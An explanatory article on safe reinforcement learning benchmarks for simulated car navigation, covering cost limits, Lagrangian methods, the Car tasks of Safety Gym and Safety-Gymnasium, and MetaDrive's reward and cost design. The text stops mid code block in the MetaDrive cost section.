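# Simulated car-navigation benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning: hazards, pedestrians, costs and fair comparison

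## Reward, cost and cost limit in a simulated driving task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep accidents, damage or other unwanted events below some level, preferably while it is still learning. Early attempts are clumsy, so researchers do most of this work in simulators. In a common test, a simulated car or small wheeled robot has to reach a goal without running into things. Several groups have published ready-made versions so that others can compare methods on the same task.

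Suppose a simulated car has to reach a goal in a yard that contains hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of environments in which a hazard is a circle on the ground. The car can enter the circle, but entering it incurs a cost. The agent is the learning program that drives the car. At each step of simulated time, the agent gets sensor readings and picks an action, such as a setting for each wheel. The simulator then moves everything forward and returns a reward, which is positive if the car got closer to the goal. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that takes in the sensor readings and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends after a fixed number of steps, or sooner if the simulator has a termination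 rule, which lists events that stop the run, such as a collision or arrival. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Researchers average it over many episodes because the layout and the agent's choices vary.

The simulator also returns a second number at each step, the cost. The simplest form, an indicator cost, is 1 if something unsafe happened on that step and 0 otherwise. A car that spends 40 steps inside hazards then has an episode cost of 40, however quickly it reached the goal. Safety Gym uses an indicator cost by default, but other environments calculate the cost differently.

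### The constrained problem

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost the problem is

maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

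where π is the policy, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, the sums run over an episode, E is the average over episodes, and d is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Among feasible policies only return matters, and an infeasible policy is not a solution at all, whatever its return.

Ray and colleagues used d = 25 in all their experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps. So a policy passes if the car does something unsafe on at most 2.5% of steps, on average. Because the limit applies to the average, a car also passes if it has nine episodes with no unsafe steps and a tenth in which it sits in a hazard for 250 steps. Stricter constraints apply to the worst episodes or to every step, but the usual constraint is on the expected sum of costs.

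The sum defined above is undiscounted, so a cost at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1. Much of the theory instead uses a discounted sum, Σ γᵗcₜ, where a discount factor γ slightly below 1 shrinks later terms. This keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and it suits the way most algorithms estimate future rewards. It also changes what d means. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 300 counts for about a twentieth of a cost at the start. Unsafe events spread evenly over 2.5% of 1,000 steps add up to 25 without discounting and to about 2.5 with it. An algorithm that compares a discounted estimate with d = 25 would therefore allow unsafe behaviour on a quarter of all steps. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines its constraint with the discounted sum, while Ray and colleagues evaluated agents on the undiscounted one. A cost limit in a published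 comparison could apply to either sum, so readers need to check which one is meant.

### Why the cost stays out of the reward

Ray and colleagues argue against replacing the cost limit with a fixed penalty, where the agent maximises reward minus w times cost, because designers cannot work out the right weight w from a desired level of safety. A designer may know that 25 unsafe steps per episode is tolerable, but there is no formula they can check before training that turns this number into a weight.

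To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the car can learn three ways to behave in the yard and the cost limit is 25.

| Behaviour | Return | Episode cost | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hazards | 20 | 60 | 14 | −10 | −40 |
| Around the hazards | 14 | 20 | 12 | 4 | −6 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

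With a weight of 0.1, the car drives straight through and incurs more than twice the permitted cost. With a weight of 1, it never leaves the start, because any movement loses points. Weights between 0.15 and 0.7 produce the sensible detour, but calculating that range requires the return and cost of all three behaviours, which training was supposed to discover. Doubling all the rewards also shifts the range to between 0.3 and 1.4, even though nothing about safety has changed and the limit is still 25.

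Sometimes no weight w selects the detour. With more clutter in the yard, for example, the detour might return only 7 at a cost of 24. It would then beat driving straight through only if w were above 0.36, and beat standing still only if w were below 0.29. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for the problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a threshold, with x between 0 and π/2. Every weight below 1 gives the answer that ignores the threshold, every weight above 1 gives the most cautious answer, and no weight gives the correct answer, which lies between them.

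Both failures in the table have happened to real agents. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred a massive cost. With a penalty of 5, it kept its cost down but never learned to earn any reward. Any penalty that worked would have to be between 1 and 5.

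Ray and colleagues gave two further reasons for preferring a cost limit to a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty weight does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. Safety requirements also usually have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty still applies to every remaining unit of cost. OpenAI's announcement post for the environments, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the fine is raised until the car meets it.

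Ray and colleagues also took up an objection from researchers in alignment, which aims to make agents behave as their users intend. The objection is that rewards go wrong because people write them badly, and people can write cost functions badly too, so constraints may just move the problem. In Safety Gym itself, for example, the easier goal task puts a fragile vase in the yard but assigns no cost to hitting it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) favours constraints but concedes that freely designed cost functions can also lead to unforeseen behaviour, and it uses only indicator costs partly for that reason.

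Ray and colleagues replied that the usual remedy, learning a reward function from human judgements, can be used to learn a cost function too. They also conjectured that separating what to do from what not to do would make the specification easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help with the next. These conjectures are plausible, but the experiments in the paper use hand-written costs and do not test them. The objection still holds in a narrower form. A cost limit removes the need to guess how much weight to give progress relative to safety, but it does not help in deciding what to count as a cost. Zero cost therefore means only that the car avoided the events to which the simulator assigns a cost.

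### How a Lagrangian method finds the weight

A Lagrangian method still subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, but adjusts the weight during training. The weight is now called the multiplier, λ, and the method looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

If a policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so a large enough λ can make the whole expression arbitrarily low. For a policy under the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy that maximizes this lowest value is therefore the best feasible policy.

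In practice the method alternates. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, measures the average episode cost, and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

where η is a step size. Then it improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, using an ordinary algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update). The combination with PPO is PPO-Lagrangian. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which goes up when the agent is over budget and can come down when it is safely under.

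This example applies the update in the first yard, with d = 25, η = 0.004 and λ starting at 0. For simplicity, we assume the car always switches to whichever behaviour scores best.

- At λ = 0 the car drives straight through, at a cost of 60. The new multiplier is 0 + 0.004 × (60 − 25) = 0.14.
- At λ = 0.14 driving straight through still scores best, 11.6 against 11.2 for the detour. The cost is 60 again, and λ rises to 0.28.
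- At λ = 0.28 the detour wins, 8.4 against 3.2. Its cost is 20, slightly under the limit, so λ falls to 0.28 + 0.004 × (20 − 25) = 0.26.

After two updates, the multiplier has reached a weight that works, without anyone having to calculate the window. But it then drops by 0.02 per update until it is back at 0.14, the car drives straight through the hazards again, and λ jumps to 0.28. This cycle of seven detours and one run through the hazards repeats, with an average cost of exactly 25.

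This is less of a malfunction than it looks, because the best solution to the constrained problem is a mixture. A car that takes the detour seven times in eight has an average cost of 25 and an average return of 14.75, which is higher than the return from always taking the detour. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that an optimal policy may have to randomise in this way. However, no single policy in the cycle is that mixture. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. If the updates never stop, the long-run behaviour meets the constraints and comes close to the best return, but the policy at any one update is not guaranteed to be near optimal. Their remedy is to give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after training.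 Most benchmark studies instead stop training and score the current policy, so in this example the result depends a good deal on whether training stops on the seventh or eighth update of the cycle.

Neural network policies change gradually instead of jumping between three behaviours, but they also oscillate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) show the cost and the multiplier rising and falling in waves a quarter of a cycle apart. They use control theory to explain that the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. To damp the waves, they add a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them,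 with the plain and PID updates as special cases.

The multiplier's starting value and step size also need choosing. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the manual for the OmniSafe software library, warns that large values of either can leave the agent with little reward and that small ones can leave it over the cost limit. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 in their simplest environments, the agent stayed within the limit but lost a substantial part of its return.

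The tuning problem has partly moved from the weight w to the step size η. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a step size is far easier to choose, because it affects how well the method solves the problem without changing the problem itself. In a classification task with a required average prediction of at least 70%, they tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. They add that a finer search might well have found a working weight. Because this is one small task outside reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are noisier, it is better evidence that step sizes are easier to choose than of how much easier they are.

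### Other families of method

Fixed-penalty methods are the special case η = 0, in which the multiplier stays at its starting value. They need no extra components and each run takes little compute, but every new weight requires another full training run. Ramirez and colleagues accept them for soft preferences with no clear threshold; smooth steering might be one. A fixed-penalty agent can still serve as a baseline in a safety benchmark, provided the study reports the number of weights tried.

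Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, calculates its multipliers from scratch at each update. It estimates how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost, then solves for the step that most improves return while keeping the predicted cost under d and the new policy close to the old one. If no such step exists, CPO takes one that only reduces cost. Its appeal is a guarantee that covers every policy during training as well as the last, but the guarantee is loose. The bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and the practical algorithm adds further approximations. In Safety Gym, the resulting errors kept CPO over the limit in nearly every environment.

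Safety layers correct the policy's actions without changing the training objective. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained a small network to predict how each action changes a safety signal, such as closeness to a wall. During learning, the layer changes each action the policy proposes only as much as needed to keep the predicted signal within its limit. For example, if the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1.0, and each unit of throttle adds 0.5, a proposed throttle of 1.0 would bring the signal to 1.3, so the layer cuts the throttle to 0.4.

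The limit here applies at every step, whereas CPO and Lagrangian methods control an average over episodes. Dalal and colleagues recorded no violations in any of ten seeds (separate training runs) on each of four tasks, while penalties in the reward did not prevent violations at any setting tried. However, the tasks involved a ball and a spaceship in confined spaces, and the method assumes that one or a few actions are enough to avoid a violation. For anything with momentum, the limit must therefore be set short of the real boundary, and a car at speed needs a larger margin than a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly.

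## The Car tasks of Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

In Safety Gym, the task of driving a car to a goal in a yard with hazards is called Car Goal. Ray and colleagues combined three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (Goal, Button and Push) at three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, so researchers can use it to check whether an agent can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 have costs, which makes six constrained tasks for each robot.

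*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and extended it. Both versions run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and have nearly identical task names, such as Safexp-CarGoal1-v0 in the original and SafetyCarGoal1-v0 in the successor. The prefix in a published table identifies the version used, which matters because Ji and colleagues also changed the car's physical parameters.

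### The Car robot

Car has two parallel wheels, each with its own motor, and a third wheel at the back that rolls freely. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, which set the force on the left and right wheels. Equal forces drive the robot straight, unequal forces turn it, and opposite forces spin it roughly in place.

Point is easier to steer than Car because one of its controls pushes it forwards or backwards and the other sets how fast it turns. Each of Car's two motors affects both speed and direction, so the policy has to keep their forces equal to drive straight. To turn by a given angle, it has to apply unequal forces and then correct for the rotation that continues afterwards. This also makes early training harder, when actions are mostly random, because noise in either wheel changes Car's speed as well as its heading, whereas noise in Point's turning control changes only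 its heading.

Car is more like a robot vacuum cleaner than a road vehicle. Ray and colleagues compare it to the simple robots used in teaching. It has no steering angle, and it drives around an open square a few metres wide, with no lanes, traffic or road speeds.

The robot's own sensors return 24 numbers. Twelve come from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which return three each. The other twelve describe the rear wheel, which can roll in any direction. Nine of these give the wheel's orientation and three give how fast it is rotating. The Point robot has only the first twelve.

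The robot senses its surroundings through a simplified version of lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. The simulated lidar divides the circle around the robot into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees and returns one number for each. The number is 0 if there is nothing within 3 metres and approaches 1 as an object gets closer, so an object 1.5 metres away gives 0.5. An object also affects the readings in neighbouring sectors, which keeps them from jumping as the robot turns. Each kind of object has a separate lidar. Car Goal at levels 1 and 2 has three, for the goal, the hazards and the vases, and together they provide 48 of the 72 values in each observation.

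By default, the lidar is what Ray and colleagues call pseudo-lidar. The code goes through a list of objects and fills in the sectors instead of tracing rays through the scene. In some ways this gives the agent more information than a real sensor would. Hazards are distinguished from vases without error, and a pillar does not hide the objects behind it. But each sector records only the nearest object of its kind, so a hazard directly behind another hazard does not show up. The lidar also reports position but not speed. Ray and colleagues used policy networks without memory, which cannot determine a moving object's direction from a single lidar reading.

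Safety Gym also has a "natural" lidar that does trace rays. Ji and colleagues found that it failed to detect low-lying objects, so agents in studies that switched it on may have been unable to detect some of the objects they were supposed to avoid.

### Goal, Button and Push

In the Goal task, the robot has to drive into a circle on the ground. As soon as it arrives, the circle moves to a new random position and everything else stays where it is, so a good policy reaches many goals in an episode.

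The Button task has four fixed buttons, one of which lights up as the target. After the robot touches it, the simulator picks a new target. In Push, the robot has to move a box into the goal circle. This is the most awkward of the three tasks for a two-wheeled robot, since it has to get behind the box before pushing it toward the goal.

Three documentation pages, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* and Safety-Gymnasium's *Push*, give the number of each element. The counts are the same for every robot.

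| Task and level | Hazards | Other elements with a cost | Elements without a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 8 | None | 1 vase |
| Goal 2 | 10 | 10 vases | None |
| Button 1 | 4 | 4 gremlins, 3 wrong buttons at a time | None |
| Button 2 | 8 | 6 gremlins, 3 wrong buttons at a time | None |
| Push 1 | 2 | None | 1 pillar |
| Push 2 | 4 | 4 pillars | None |

In Goal, the area grows from a square 3 metres wide at level 1 to one 4 metres wide at level 2, and the number of hazards per square metre falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Level 2 is still more crowded because its vases bring the number of objects with a cost to 1.25 per square metre. The vases also give the agent a second kind of object to learn about.

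The reward for the Goal task has two parts:

rₜ = β (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) + R_goal × [goal reached at step t]

Here Dₜ is the distance to the goal after step t, β is a scaling factor, and the square bracket is 1 if the robot has just reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The documentation calls β a discount factor, but it is unrelated to γ, which discounts later rewards. Safety Gym sets both β and R_goal to 1 by default in *engine.py*, the source file that builds its environments.

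Because the first part of the reward depends on changes in distance, it adds up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whichever route the car takes. Driving in circles therefore adds no reward, and a detour around a hazard does not directly reduce the reward for reaching a particular goal. But detours take time, so the car reaches fewer goals before the episode ends, which is why return and cost conflict in this task. When a new goal appears, the code resets the stored distance so that the car is not penalised for suddenly being far from its target.

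Button uses the same formula with the distance to the target button. Push has one distance term for the robot approaching the box and another for the box approaching the goal. By default, the first term switches off within 0.4 metres of the box, so the robot can drive round to the other side without losing reward.

All three tasks run for 1,000 steps. Collisions don't end an episode, so a car that drives into a pillar can keep adding to its cost. Episodes end early only for technical reasons, such as when the code fails to find room for a new goal or when the physics simulation breaks down, which gives a reward of −10. A few such breakdowns could noticeably lower an average return, so they are worth logging.

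The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot just memorise a route. The code rejects layouts in which objects are too close together, and it raises an error if the robot would start with a cost.

Safety Gym's *engine.py* adds 1 to the environment's seed at each reset and generates the next layout from the result, so seeds 0 and 1 produce nearly the same sequence of starting layouts, shifted by one episode. Ray and colleagues trained Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If all of those episodes come from one copy of the environment, a test layout is new only when its seed is outside the 10,000 used in training.

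### What triggers a cost

According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation of its objects, a robot incurs a cost for being in a hazard when the distance between its position and the centre of the circle is at most the hazard's radius. A wheel can therefore overlap the edge without incurring a cost. Hazards do not slow the robot down, so the shortest route to a goal often goes straight across them.

Vases are small, light blocks that represent fragile objects. With the default settings in *engine.py*, touching a vase incurs one cost and making it move incurs another. A vase that is still sliding after the car has driven off keeps incurring the movement cost until it almost stops. Another setting penalizes how far the vase has moved from its original place, but its default weight is zero, so a displaced vase incurs no further cost once it is at rest and the car has left it.

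Pillars are rigid cylinders, and the agent incurs a cost on every step that it touches one. Unlike hazards, pillars also block the agent's path. Even an agent that ignored cost would have some reason to avoid them, because getting stuck against one would stop it from earning reward.

In the Button task, touching any button except the target incurs a cost. After a correct press, the buttons disappear from the robot's sensors for 10 steps, during which touching them incurs no cost. Without this pause, a robot still touching the button it had just correctly pressed could immediately incur a cost, because the target has changed.

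Gremlins, the only elements that move by themselves, are small blocks that travel around a circle with a default radius of 0.3 metres. The robot incurs a cost for touching one. *engine.py* also has settings for a cost when the robot is within 0.2 metres of a gremlin, so anyone building a custom task should check whether near misses count.

None of the Goal, Button or Push tasks contains a pedestrian. Gremlins are sometimes the closest thing to a person crossing the road, but they have no destinations and do not slow down or step aside for the car. They move in a fixed loop, so avoiding them depends on timing. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not fully cover safety constraints related to people.

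### How separate costs become one indicator

At each step, Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe event as well as a combined cost. Ray and colleagues used only the combined one in their experiments. If cₜ,ₖ is the cost of kind k at step t, the default combined cost is

cₜ = 1 if Σₖ cₜ,ₖ > 0, and cₜ = 0 otherwise.

The separate costs can initially be quite different. Safety-Gymnasium calculates the hazard cost as the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from the centre, so it grows as the robot goes deeper. Suppose a car is 0.2 metres from the centre of a hazard with a radius of 0.3 metres, while pushing a vase at 0.5 metres per second. The hazard cost is 0.1, the cost for touching the vase is 1, and the cost for its movement is 0.5. The total is 1.6, which the indicator turns into 1.

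A car that only just crosses the edge of a hazard also gets a cost of 1, as does a car that is in a hazard, touching a vase and hitting another vase at high speed. Once the car has incurred a cost on a given step, further violations on that step don't add to it. An agent that cannot avoid a hazard therefore has no reason to avoid hitting a vase inside it, unless doing so would lead to further costs later.

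Ji and colleagues criticise Safety Gym for this, arguing that hitting a vase harder should cost more and that an agent loses useful information when several simultaneous violations look the same as one. This is a fair complaint about learning, but the indicator makes the result much easier to interpret. An episode cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. Without the indicator, the cost would add together metres of depth, metres per second and counts of contacts, so it would be hard to say what a limit of 25 allowed.

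Safety-Gymnasium kept the indicator despite that criticism. According to the reference for its base task class, `constrain_indicator` is true by default, which makes all costs either 1 or 0 on a given step. The results published by Ji and colleagues are consistent with this, since even their highest-cost agents have average episode costs below 1,000, the maximum for an indicator over 1,000 steps.

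Changing this setting without changing the cost limit would make a comparison meaningless. With the indicator, a car that needs 30 steps to drive through the middle of a hazard with a radius of 0.3 incurs a cost of 30, which is over a limit of 25. Without the indicator, the cost at each step is the car's depth in the hazard, which averages 0.15, so the same crossing costs about 4.5 and the car could make it five times within the limit. The quickest way to check which setting an installed version uses is to put the robot in a hazard and print the cost.

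Safety Gym reports some of the separate cost entries only when the corresponding event happens, according to ALF, a reinforcement learning library with a wrapper for the environment. A missing entry therefore means zero, and a logging script that skips missing values would average over only the unsafe steps.

### A short Car Goal episode

The following example uses the default values in *engine.py*, which individual tasks can override. The reward parameters β and R_goal are both 1, and the goal and hazards each have a radius of 0.3 metres. The car's route and its top speed of 0.02 metres per step are invented. The example stops after 155 steps, whereas a real episode lasts 1,000.

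The first goal is 2 metres away, with a hazard about halfway. The car drives straight at the goal, through the hazard. The next goal appears 1.5 metres away. On the way, the car bumps into a vase, backs off and then curves around another hazard.

| Steps | What happens | Reward | Cost at level 1 | Cost if vases count, as at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | Drives towards the first goal | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
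| 36–65 | Crosses the hazard | 0.60 | 30 | 30 |
| 66–85 | Drives on and enters the goal | 0.40 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 86–90 | Pushes a vase while moving slowly towards the next goal | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| 91–93 | Backs away while the vase slides on | −0.03 | 0 | 3 |
| 94–155 | Goes around a hazard and enters the second goal | 1.18 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.90 | 30 | 38 |

On step 36, the car moves from 1.30 to 1.28 metres from the goal, so the reward is 0.02. It is now in the hazard, so the cost is 1. On step 85, the distance drops from 0.32 to 0.30 metres and the car enters the goal, so the reward is 0.02 + 1 = 1.02. On step 91, the car moves 0.01 metres further from the goal, so the reward is −0.01.

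The total can be checked without adding up the steps. The car got 1.70 metres closer to the first goal and 1.20 metres closer to the second, and it reached both goals, so the return is 1.70 + 1.20 + 2 = 4.90. The negative rewards on steps 91 to 93 did not change the total, because the car had to make up the distance it lost.

This car has used up its whole cost limit of 25 on one hazard. The shortest path around the edge is only about 9 centimetres longer than the straight line, so at this speed the car would have earned the same reward for the first goal and arrived on step 90 instead of step 85. In practice the detour takes longer, because Car has to turn and straighten out, and with eight hazards around, the way past one may lead into the next. But the example shows why an agent with good control of its wheels should be able to avoid most of the cost without giving up most of the return.

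### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

Much of the work in Safety-Gymnasium went into the software. Safety Gym connects to MuJoCo through mujoco-py, a library whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. According to the Safety-Gymnasium package page, Safety Gym depends on a version of that library from October 2019. Ji and colleagues also describe conflicts with versions of the numerical library NumPy. Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command. At each step, it returns the cost as a separate value alongside the reward, whereas Safety Gym puts the cost in a dictionary of extra information, so old training scripts will not run unchanged.

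Ji and colleagues also adjusted the model parameters of Point and Car because both oscillated too much when driving. This probably makes the robots easier to control, but returns from Safety Gym's Car and Safety-Gymnasium's Car now come from robots with different parameters. Testing a new method on one version against baseline scores copied from a paper on the other is therefore not a fair comparison, even if the task has the same name.

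Racecar is a new vehicle that behaves more like a real car. Its dynamics follow the MIT Racecar, a small research vehicle. One control sets the target speed of the rear wheels, and the other sets the angle of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees to either side. Unlike Car, it cannot turn on the spot. It has to drive in an arc or manoeuvre back and forth to turn around, so it needs to start avoiding a hazard earlier. Racecar is a better choice than Car for questions about road vehicles, although the yard and the objects in it are the same. Ji and colleagues also added a four-legged robot called Ant.

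The Safety-Gymnasium project site lists eight constrained tasks for Car and the same eight for Racecar: Goal, Button, Push and Circle, each at two levels. Circle existed in Safety Gym only as a debugging task. Its reward is

R = (v · [−y, x]) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − d|)

where (x, y) is the robot's position, v is its velocity and d is the radius of the circle. The top of the fraction is large when the robot moves fast around the centre, and the bottom grows as it strays from the circle. At level 1, there is a cost of 1 whenever the robot is too far to the left or right, beyond two invisible-to-physics walls that cut off the sides of the circle. Level 2 adds walls on the other two sides.

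At level 1, the best route within the constraint follows the circle except where the walls block it, and there it follows the walls. Circle is a useful contrast to Goal because its boundary is in the same place every time. The task therefore tests whether an agent can work right up to a known limit, with much less luck involved than among Goal's randomly placed hazards.

Safety-Gymnasium also has tasks in which the agent sees only colour camera images, with or without depth. Safety Gym had basic support for this, but its scenes were made of simple geometric shapes. Two of the new settings involve driving. In Race, the vehicle has to reach a goal without straying onto the grass or hitting objects beside the track, and it starts further away at level 2. In FormulaOne, it starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to avoid barriers and fences, which are denser around the checkpoints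 at level 2. Other camera tasks take place on a construction site, with machines to operate, restricted areas, fuel drums and, in one case, other robots.

These scenes look more like driving than the yard does, but they mostly make perception harder. The agent has to find the edge of the track from pixels instead of getting that information from the pseudo-lidar. The task descriptions for Race and FormulaOne include no oncoming traffic or pedestrians. A low cost in FormulaOne is therefore evidence that an agent can avoid fixed barriers using a camera, but not that it can cope with other road users.

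### Bullet-Safety-Gym, GUARD and CRAX

Gronauer (2022) built Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of 16 environments, on PyBullet, a free physics engine. Its Car has four wheels and a steering angle, so it is closer to Racecar than to Safety Gym's two-wheeled Car. The Bullet-Safety-Gym Car can drive in a circle between boundaries, run along a corridor under a speed limit, collect some objects while avoiding others, or reach a series of goals among obstacles. The last task is the closest to Car Goal, but the scores are not comparable because the vehicle and physics engine differ. The project is no longer under development. Its description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym* page, marks the code as archived and directs users to Safety-Gymnasium.

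GUARD, a benchmark that Weiye Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a robot, a task and a set of things to avoid, as Safety Gym does. The robots it adds are mainly legged machines, arms and a drone, and its new tasks include chasing and defending. It is useful for testing whether a method works on very different bodies, but it adds little for car navigation.

CRAX (2026) rebuilds the navigation tasks to run on graphics processors. It has no Car robot, so experiments with Car still require Safety-Gymnasium or the original Safety Gym.

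## Road driving among vehicles and obstacles in MetaDrive

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator of the same name in which the agent drives along a road to a destination while other vehicles make their own journeys. None of the driving tasks in Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium puts the car on a road with other traffic. MetaDrive's graphics are less realistic than those of some other driving simulators, but it runs at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC.

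The agent controls the car with two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. By default, each step consists of five physics updates of 0.02 seconds, according to MetaDrive's *Environments* documentation page. A step therefore lasts 0.1 seconds, and 1,000 steps cover 100 seconds of driving.

The main sensor is a lidar with 240 readings around the car and a range of 50 metres. Each reading gives the relative distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. Safety Gym has a separate lidar for each kind of object, whereas in MetaDrive the agent has to tell a cone from a lorry by the pattern of readings. The agent also gets the car's speed, heading and distance from the edges of the road, and the positions of checkpoints about 50 metres apart along the route.

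### Building a road and adding traffic

MetaDrive assembles its roads from blocks, such as straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts and intersections. Each block has sockets, which are short stretches of straight road where another block can attach. Li and colleagues build a map as follows:

1. Pick a type of block at random and randomise its details, such as the number of lanes or the sharpness of the curve.
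2. Rotate the block so that one of its sockets lines up with a socket on the existing road.
3. If the new block crosses the existing road, discard it and try another.
4. If a set number of attempts fail, remove the previous block and continue from there.

The process stops when the map has the required number of blocks. Users can also fix the order of the blocks with a string of letters. For example, "SCrRX" produces a straight, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and an intersection. The details of each block still vary, so the same string gives many different roads.

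Each map has a numbered seed, which makes it easy to keep training and test roads separate. The documentation's example trains on seeds 1000 to 1999 and tests on seeds 0 to 199. But according to MetaDrive's *Configuration*, the ordinary environment, MetaDriveEnv, has only one map by default, so an agent will train on a single road unless the user changes the setting.

The other vehicles react to the agent's car and follow rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. These rules are based partly on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front. By default, the vehicles stand still until the agent comes close, which makes encounters more frequent. In another mode, they start driving immediately and reappear elsewhere after finishing their journeys, which keeps the traffic flowing.

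A traffic density setting controls the number of vehicles. According to MetaDrive's documentation, the average over ten maps is 8 vehicles at the default density of 0.1 and 43.4 at 0.5. The documentation also cautions that the setting has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles, so a study should report both.

### What SafeMetaDriveEnv adds

SafeMetaDriveEnv is MetaDrive's environment for safe reinforcement learning. It scatters traffic cones, warning triangles, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles over the road, so the agent often has to brake or change lanes in traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

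A setting called the accident probability controls the number of obstacles. It isn't the chance that the agent will have an accident. The number of obstacles doesn't rise in proportion to the setting. In the documentation's example, a road made of five curves has 12 obstacles at a setting of 0.1 and 27 at the maximum of 1, so the obstacles also need to be counted rather than inferred from the setting.

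MetaDriveEnv accepts the same setting, so researchers can also put obstacles on its roads, for instance to test how much it matters that a collision ends the episode.

### The reward

On an ordinary step, the reward is

rₜ = c₁ (dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + c₂ vₜ / v_max

where dₜ is the car's position along its lane in metres, vₜ is its speed and v_max is 80 km/h. The defaults are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. An optional multiplier reduces the progress reward when the car strays from the middle of its lane, but it is off by default.

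Certain events replace this reward with a fixed number. The table lists MetaDriveEnv's default rewards and costs from MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, and the termination rule in each environment.

| Event | Reward on that step | Cost | Ends a MetaDriveEnv episode | Ends a SafeMetaDriveEnv episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
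| Leaving the road | −5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Hitting a vehicle | −5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Hitting an object | −5 | 1 | Yes | No |

Suppose a car drives 300 metres to its destination at a steady 36 km/h. It covers 1 metre per step and receives a reward of 1 + 0.1 × 36/80 = 1.045 each time. The reward for the last step is 10 instead, so the return is 299 × 1.045 + 10 = 322.5.

At 72 km/h the car earns 2.09 per step but needs only 150 steps, and the return is 321.4. Driving twice as fast adds almost nothing to the return, even though the reward formula includes speed. The speed bonus is larger per step but collected over fewer steps, so the total depends on distance.

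Speed still matters during training if the algorithm discounts later rewards, and it affects the score if slow cars run out of time. But an agent that slows down for obstacles and still arrives loses almost no return, whereas a delayed agent in Car Goal reaches fewer goals. The return in MetaDrive also depends heavily on the length of the road, so when Li and colleagues test agents on many maps, they prefer to report the share of episodes in which the car arrives.

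### One cost per step

The documentation prints the code for the cost. In simplified form, it is

```
cost = 0
if the car is off the road:           cost = out_of_road_cost
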